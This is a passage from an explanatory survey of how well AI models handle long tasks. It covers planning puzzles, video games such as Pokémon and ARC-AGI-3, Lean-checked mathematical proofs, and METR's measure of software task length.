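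Bohnet and colleagues also report that Gemini solved larger problems than LAMA, but they allowed the planners only 60 seconds, so their result is weaker evidence than the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues.

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about length in *SokoBench*. They reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the open model GPT-oss 120B got worse once the solution took more than 25 moves, and Monti and colleagues suggest a fundamental limit on planning ahead. But the corridor requires no planning, because the only useful move is to keep going the same way. They also suggest that the models may miscount the squares, with a small risk of error at each one, which would be a failure of execution, much like the errors in the running sum.

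Models also struggle with problems that require search. In the elevator problems of Corrêa and colleagues, carrying one passenger at a time always works, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of these 45 problems but only 15 of 45 in full Sokoban, where a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban was also hard for the classical planners, the best of which solved 22.

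Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities behind such results. They gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. The statistical model that fitted the answers best has two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and two difficulties for each question, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

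The function $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. $\theta_1$ mattered most for questions about single actions, such as whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. It rose with larger models and longer reasoning. $\theta_2$ mattered most for questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state, and it hardly rose. Letting models record visited states and dead ends in files did not improve overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use them. Longer reasoning therefore helped these models follow a sequence of actions more than it helped them consider the alternatives. The study includes no model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it does not show that frontier models have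 the same weakness.

### Adding a verifier or a planner

In Kambhampati's remedy, which he calls LLM-Modulo, the LLM proposes a plan and an outside program checks it. If the plan fails, the program reports what is wrong, for example that the hand tried to pick up a block with another on top, and the LLM tries again. If the program has the right rules, every plan it accepts is valid, but the method succeeds only if the LLM eventually proposes a valid plan.

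With this kind of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems that it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 Mystery problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested this feedback loop with o1-preview. The score rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds on long Blocksworld problems, and from 12.7% to 43.6% on small Sokoban problems. The cost of the long Blocksworld test rose from $52 to $139. The model could therefore correct most of its failures on long Blocksworld problems once a program had pointed out the errors.

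An LLM can also leave the search to a classical planner. *PDDLCoder* (2026) has the model translate a problem into PDDL, the formal language these planners take as input. The planner can only solve the problem as the model wrote it, which may be why planning tools helped only modestly in Monti and colleagues' corridor puzzles. In *LeanPlan* (2026), the LLM writes a heuristic, a rule for estimating how far a state is from the goal, and a proof that the rule never overestimates. With such a heuristic, a standard search method is guaranteed to find a shortest plan.

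It is reasonable to count a task as automated when such a combination completes it, since no person does any of the reasoning. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made a similar argument about Go and chess, which they considered within reach of machine learning because a computer can simulate them exactly. A planning problem with complete rules can also be simulated exactly, and classical planners solved many such problems long before LLMs existed.

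Kambhampati and colleagues point out that someone still has to write the verifier's rules, which can take substantial work. A company that writes the rules for its deliveries once and reuses them every day has automated the planning, but much of the work remains if an expert has to formalise each new problem by hand. On a travel-planning test, the loop raised o1-preview's score from 10% to 65%, but it could only enforce requirements that a program can check, such as a budget.

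### The dispute now

Kambhampati's group softened its position when o1 appeared. In October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues called reasoning models "significantly better–but still fallible" plan generators. They still wanted an outside verifier to guarantee the result, because they consider a high success rate insufficient where a wrong plan could do harm. Corrêa and colleagues reply that the question of whether LLMs can plan "is settling", because the best models now match leading planners in a single attempt without tools. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes LLMs' planning ability as contested.

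The two sides partly agree. Corrêa and colleagues accept that an LLM can't guarantee that its plan is valid or as short as possible, and they checked every plan with a validator before counting it. They also accept that LLMs use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, which typically needed seconds on one processor core. Kambhampati's remaining objection is about reliability and energy use, and it would apply equally to plans of any length.

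## Video games that depend on distant events

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell illustrated their fourth criterion with video games that depend on distant events and background knowledge. Unlike a planning puzzle, such a game often hides its rules and most of its map, so the player has to explore the rooms and remember what they contain.

### Rare rewards in Montezuma's Revenge

The first points in *Montezuma's Revenge* come from a key in the opening room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the route: down a ladder, onto a pole, onto a platform, down a second ladder, past an enemy and up a third ladder to the key. The Atari program that Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015 scored 0 after 200 million frames. It learned by trial and error, pressing random buttons some of the time and making actions more likely when points followed. Random presses almost never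 reached the key, so the program had no points to learn from.

Suppose random play gets through each of these seven parts one time in ten. A player who restarts from the beginning on every attempt then reaches the key once in ten million attempts. A player who can save the game after each part needs only about ten tries per part, or 70 in all.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, used this idea in a method called Go-Explore. They thought that earlier programs lost track of promising places, and that random actions on the way back threw them off course. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached and repeats four steps:

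1. It picks a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. It loads the saved state of the game, which puts it back there at once.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
4. It shrinks each frame to a coarse grey image and treats frames that now look the same as one place. It adds new places to the archive and keeps the best route to each.

This produces a fixed list of button presses, which fails if the game behaves slightly differently. So in a second phase, the researchers trained a neural network on the best routes while adding randomness to the game.

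| Player | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier program | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore with coarse images | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |
| The same information, without loading saved states | 97,728 |

The human world record was 1.2 million.

Most of this success depended on Go-Explore loading saved states, which requires a simulator, so it falls under the exception that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made for Go and chess. But a simulator was not enough by itself. UCT, a search method that tries continuations from the current position, scored 0 on the same game. The 2019 paper *Go-Explore*, the first on that method, notes that UCT ignores which states it visited in earlier planning steps.

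The version in the last row of the table had to play its way back to each place, so loading saved states is not necessary. But it still practised in a game that it could restart at any time. No version had any knowledge of what a key is for. Random trials made up for this, and the highest scores came after the researchers had specified that rooms and keys matter. Go-Explore therefore showed that a program can find a long sequence of actions when rewards are very rare, but did not show that it can reason from background knowledge.

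### How a language model keeps track of a long game

LLMs learned much of this from their training text, including that keys open doors. They have more trouble with memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window, and a game with tens of thousands of turns does not fit in it. The software around the model, which developers call a harness, determines what stays in the window, what the model can look up and which buttons it can press.

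*PRO-LONG* (2026), a paper on memory for game-playing agents, distinguishes information in the context window from information a model could retrieve, for example from a log file or saved notes. Many harnesses also use compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. Both notes and summaries require the model to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. If it leaves out a locked door it saw 5,000 turns ago, better reasoning later may not recover that fact.

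Models have become better at taking notes. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by qingze, recounts a comparison that Anthropic published. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including one with lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges.

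Keeping everything in the prompt mixes useful facts with irrelevant ones. *AgenticSTS* (2026) instead builds a new prompt of limited size for every decision in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that takes hundreds of decisions. Its agent won three of ten games without stored strategic advice and six of ten with it. Ten games are too few to be sure that the advice helped, but both win rates are higher than the 16% that the developer reports for human players at the same difficulty.

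### Pokémon

*Pokémon Red* and *Blue* are role-playing games for children in which the player crosses a large map, wins eight badges and defeats a final group of opponents. Items found in one place open the way in another, often much later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in May 2025 after 813 hours. GamesRadar+'s *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* reports that it took about half as long after changes to the setup. Its harness provided extensive help, including a map and separate agents for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. By 2026, Gemini had also finished the game with a harness much like the simpler one Claude used.

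Claude took longer. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a blog post about the project, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 spent its steps, each of which is one round of looking at the screen, reasoning and pressing buttons:

| Part of *Pokémon Red* | Steps taken by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Start of the game to the Silph Co. building | 29,000 |
| Silph Co. | just over 50,000 |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 |
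| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 |
| Victory Road | unfinished |

In Silph Co., the model needed a key card that was lying on the ground. It searched the same floors of the building for weeks, and even when it noticed the card, it often mistook it for an irrelevant character. In the mansion, it could not work out which switches opened which barriers, and it recorded its wrong conclusions in its notes. In Victory Road, it had to push boulders onto switches that it could not see.

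The closest match to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's example caused much less trouble. To push boulders, a player needs a skill called Strength, which they get by trading a set of gold teeth found in the Safari Zone. Opus 4.5 left the teeth behind. *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 follow-up* calls this a clear failure of long-term planning, but the model later identified what it had missed and quickly went back, helped by notes from its first visit.

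Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after only about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and the blog post treats this as the decisive improvement. Its harness had also changed to let it zoom in, store screenshots and press more buttons in one step, so its step count is not comparable with earlier ones.

One viewer disagreed that vision was the main problem. The viewer wrote that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the switch looked different from other tiles, but dismissed it as decoration and pushed boulders around at random. It once wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files. On this account, the model failed because of poor strategy and lost memory, and a better image of the tile would not have fixed either problem.

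Pokémon is also a weak test of discovery, because the models have read walkthroughs. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze found that Claude Fable 5, playing a later game in the series, wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it. Software can also take over much of the work. In *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Downing (2026) describes a non-LLM system that finished Pokémon Red in under a week by picking from lists of choices, while Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends.

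### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed a test in which walkthroughs do not help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents 135 new games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no rules and no goal, and has to infer both by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

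The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level counts

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for that level. Later levels have more weight.

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two slightly newer models that also scored below 1%. Many of their mistakes came early. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found out by its sixth action how to turn a container and dip it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. In another, it won the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking does, then failed the second level because it kept that theory. GPT-5.5 often mistook a game for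 a familiar one such as *Breakout*. These models failed to infer the rules, though applying them would have taken only a short chain of reasoning.

Scores then rose within months, according to the results table that ARC Prize publishes:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
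| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller models still do badly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 5.81% in October.

Part of the rise comes from better memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. With it, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting, including "none". Retaining more from earlier turns thus mattered more than reasoning longer before each move. But memory does not explain the whole rise, since 62.7% with notes alone is far above anything the models of March achieved.

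With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for individual games, such as a maze solver that it extended with rules for combat and moving guards. The foundation points out that the games are small and deterministic, unlike most real settings.

### Reasoning and perception

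Low scores on these games could also come from poor perception. The foundation argued that perception was not the limit, because a harness built by researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game with the same images. But on another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as short strings of text, and in this form people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The text versions are not exact copies, but the result suggests that spatial layout accounted for some of the human advantage. The two findings are compatible, since a good harness can also make up for weak spatial reasoning.

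In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested perception separately from long games. They wrote 544 short questions that should be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. At least three of four people had solved the original question in each family, usually in about a minute. The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times, without tools.

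The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, while individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right. The models did worse when they had to be consistent. The main score is the probability that four attempts at each of the four variants, drawn from the six, are all correct. If a model gets one question right five times out of six, its chance of passing on that question is

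$$\binom{5}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{3}$$

On this stricter measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%.

Visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning helped little with visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

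The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, because 58% of them include an image and the researchers kept only questions that some model had got wrong. This choice does not account for the difference in how much reasoning helped. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. A longer chain of thought cannot correct a misread image, and in a game the model may record the mistake in its notes and be misled by it for thousands of steps. But the best models are catching up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision by the consistency measure, and its predecessor finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

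### Games that remain hard

Most of the failures so far happened because the models failed to recognise objects, remember facts or infer rules, and few happened because the games required long reasoning. Pokémon players can also recover from mistakes, since a player who loses a battle can continue from an earlier place. Claude got past several obstacles mainly by persisting.

NetHack is a better candidate for a game in which length itself matters. The player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and manages equipment over thousands of turns, and the game ends when the character dies, so a single bad decision can undo all earlier progress. NetHack is the hardest of six games in *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark for language models. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), BALROG measures progress by how deep the character gets and how much experience it gains, on a scale based on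 human games. In 2024, every model was very far from finishing. Models did worse when they saw images as well as text, but they also failed with text alone, so perception cannot be the whole explanation.

In July 2026, *PRO-LONG* listed NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 as games in which leading models made little progress without a harness. GPT-6 nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 in September. An exercise in the October textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still has students run agents on BALROG without expecting a high NetHack score from the model, the agent or the student, which is a cautious judgement about a game that most people also lose.

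Learning from one game to the next is a separate difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, models played the opening part of a cooperative card game up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and the instructions encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Despite their notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with repetition and stayed far below an expert human's score of about 20 out of 21. A person may also need dozens of playthroughs, each lasting two to four hours, to master the game. Memory size was probably not the main reason the models failed to improve, because only Claude Fable models benefited significantly when Epoch AI let the conversation grow beyond 250,000 tokens before compacting it.

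## Mathematical proofs and long calculations

Each line of a mathematical proof relies on earlier lines, so one false line can invalidate everything after it. Some proofs run to hundreds of pages. AI researchers forecasting what machines would learn to do expected mathematics to come last.

### What researchers forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in mid-2016 about when AI would reach 32 milestones. Respondents placed two mathematical milestones furthest in the future. One was to "perform as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. The other was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems.

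*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Mathematics again came last, this time out of 39 tasks and behind wiring a new house (17 years). The mathematical task was to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input.

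| Milestone | Survey | Median forecast | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 33.8 years | about 2050 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2016 | 43.4 years | about 2059 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2023 | 22 years | about 2045 |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem | 2023 | 27 years | about 2050 |

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best human entrant had scored 90. In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems and produced hundreds of new theorems, although people still chose many of the questions.

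The medians come from few responses, and respondents disagreed widely. In 2016, only 45 people answered the Putnam question and 31 answered the one about theorems. In the same survey, the forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 30 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. Forecasts also depended on how the question was framed. In 2023, the forecast for that milestone was 17 years when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years when they named a probability for a given year.

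Respondents to the milestone questions gave dates but were not asked for their reasons. They may have thought that machines would be unable to handle long proofs, or unable to find new ideas.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines an even number as twice some whole number, so the two numbers are $2m$ and $2n$. They then give $m+n$ as the number whose double is the sum, and cite the rule that $2m + 2n = 2(m+n)$. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Most people writing Lean proofs start from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

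A checker of this kind stops errors from accumulating. Without one, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never get all 1,000 steps of a long proof right. If Lean rejects every wrong step, the model can retry each step until it passes, which takes about $1000/0.9 \approx 1{,}111$ attempts in total. LeCun's argument about long outputs is therefore weak here. But the calculation assumes that the model can identify a useful next step. Lean detects a false step at once, but it accepts a valid step that does not help complete the proof.

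Lean and a Go simulator both give a program exact feedback with little computation. Both also produce training data without human labelling, because a theorem with a checked proof is an input with a correct output. Proofs are still harder than Go. A game of Go always ends with a result, so even weak players generate labels, while a failed search for a proof may mean that the statement is false or only that it is difficult. A mathematician can also introduce any definition or intermediate claim, whereas a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from. Finally, a program that learns to prove theorems needs a supply of statements of suitable difficulty. AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength because it played against itself.

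Lean also cannot tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone defines "even" wrongly, the kernel will happily accept a theorem about some other kind of number. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the reactions to that proof, Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about any AI-written Lean proof:

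1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can answer the last three questions. A person has to answer the first, but it concerns only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried this approach on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for secondary school students. Its system AlphaProof combined a language model with the search and self-training of AlphaZero. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements and learning from the proofs that Lean verified. After people had translated the contest problems into Lean, AlphaProof solved three, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together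 they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while students get four and a half hours for three problems.

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. Both worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit, and people graded their proofs. For arguments of a page or two, models no longer needed a program to check their steps.

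In 2026 the targets became open research problems. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, lists OpenAI's results: a May disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, then ten results in August and hundreds of papers in October. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's digest.

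The longest chain of reasoning that summer was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and in 2024 Buzzard started a project to write a proof in Lean, which he expected to take years. Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely on its own, completed the Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. Because a proof was already known, the task was closer to execution than to planning.

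Claude divided the work into small pieces. Each of the 29,511 theorems was a separate task in a shared graph, which recorded the other theorems that each one depended on. Anthropic reports that the proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding automatically generated code, or roughly 356 per theorem. In Lean, the proof of a later theorem needs only the statement of an earlier one, so no agent had to keep the whole argument in its context. MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in a similar way, but in that case the researchers had designed the steps.

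On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, disputes the credit with OpenAI. The dispute makes it hard to say how far the result meets the survey's condition of no further human input.

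Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day, notes that both groups relied on Lean. But a formal proof does not guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. According to Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written argument. The theorem is still proved, but readers cannot assume that Lean checked the written version.

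### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

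$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ above 2,657 (on the right, $\pi$ is the usual constant). Below one trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula allows the estimate to be off by no more than 1.1 million.

In August 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis still seemed far off, although an unreleased Claude model had just raised a known bound concerning the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model tried 650 unsuccessful ideas before it coordinated about 60 subagents, and that it wrote 31 million tokens. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than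 it had been a week earlier.

Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, the primes ending in 7. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months. The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to count the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

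$$N \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

A large $m$ gives a strong bound, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the matching situation for the primes. This led the pair to try a chain of theta lifts, a construction from the theory of automorphic forms, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge has little expertise in that part of the theory and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

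The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Written versions had exceeded 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short description of the argument made no sense, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct by Buzzard's four criteria. People had written and vetted the formal statement in Mathlib before the proof existed, work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem.

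In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check of all 175,187 files. The theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and smaller results) and on no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. If each declaration were unchecked and had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that all were right would be about 23%.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has 76,000 lines and the readable one has 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition. Even the readable edition is less than a fiftieth as long as the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were due to how it was written rather than how much reasoning the theorems require.

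Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI or a formal checker. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours of the posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

### A hard result in five pages

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns vectors into other vectors and respects addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector. This is because every such operator has an eigenvector, a vector it only rescales. In infinite dimensions,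 an operator may have no eigenvectors. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, the most common kind of infinite-dimensional space, still has a closed invariant subspace of this kind.

Claude constructed one that has none. According to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), the paper is five pages long, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The 1987 counterexample by Per Enflo, for a more general type of space, took about a hundred pages.

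The problem had gone unsolved for so long because nobody could find the right construction. Working through the construction takes comparatively few steps, but the search for it may have been much longer than the paper. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August did not build on one another as the lines of a proof do, so even a search that fills millions of tokens can consist of many fairly short chains of reasoning.

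### Physics calculations without a formal checker

Most long calculations in science have no equivalent of Lean. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Each was well defined, had a single final answer, and would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions.

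Nobody checked the model's steps while it worked, so it either made very few errors or corrected them itself. If a calculation takes 100 dependent steps and the model corrects nothing, a 98% success rate requires an error rate of about one in 5,000 steps. The number of steps is an assumption, and the model can reach a right answer despite mistakes that cancel out. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a day's worth of dependent reasoning is too long for a model without a formal checker. It is weaker evidence about work in which a physicist first has to decide what to calculate.

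### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

In November 2026, Quanta Magazine ran an article headlined *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A line through two points with rational coordinates normally meets the curve at a third such point, so a few points can generate infinitely many others. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high.

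In August, Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. The previous record was 29, and the last advance by people alone had taken 18 years, according to Spektrum's German report *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude found the curves in days. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li (2026) published a curve with 32 independent points in *Rank ≥ 32*, and theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on social media that the three had the record again.

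Quanta reports that the searches that raised the record from 29 to 32 used AI and a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI made an existing method much more productive, but did not supply a new one or settle whether ranks have a limit. This gap has little to do with the length of a reasoning chain, because such a search tests a huge number of candidate curves, and hardly any test depends on another.

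### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The medallists accept that language models can solve important open problems. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they see solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

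Yicai's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, summarises the argument. In the past, the solution to a famous problem usually brought a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until students could learn it, which sometimes took decades. The medallists fear that a stream of true-or-false answers will crowd out this work, and that students will lose the problems they use to learn how to do research. They also complain that companies have announced some solutions too hastily to explain the new ideas or credit earlier work.

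Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that the standard for understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages by many authors, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

Length matters in this dispute because people have to read the proofs. Neither side argues that a proof can be too long for a machine to find. Rubinstein has begun a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems, and the draft of 22 November has 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them, and it still relies on the Lean code for the missing parts.

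## Software projects measured in human working time

Programming tasks range from picking out the right file to projects that take months, and a program can often check the result. They therefore allow a finer test of the effect of task length than Olympiad problems or famous conjectures do. METR, a research non-profit, uses such tasks to measure how long a task AI agents can complete, based on the time a human expert needs.

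### Timing people and testing agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five of them show the range:

| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
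| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data files, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

The 66 shortest tasks have a single step and take a person 1 to 30 seconds, much like the tasks in Ng's one-second rule. The longest take up to 30 hours.

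Professionals with about five years of experience on average did most of the tasks against the clock, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length themselves. They then had each AI agent attempt every task about eight times and fitted a curve to its results:

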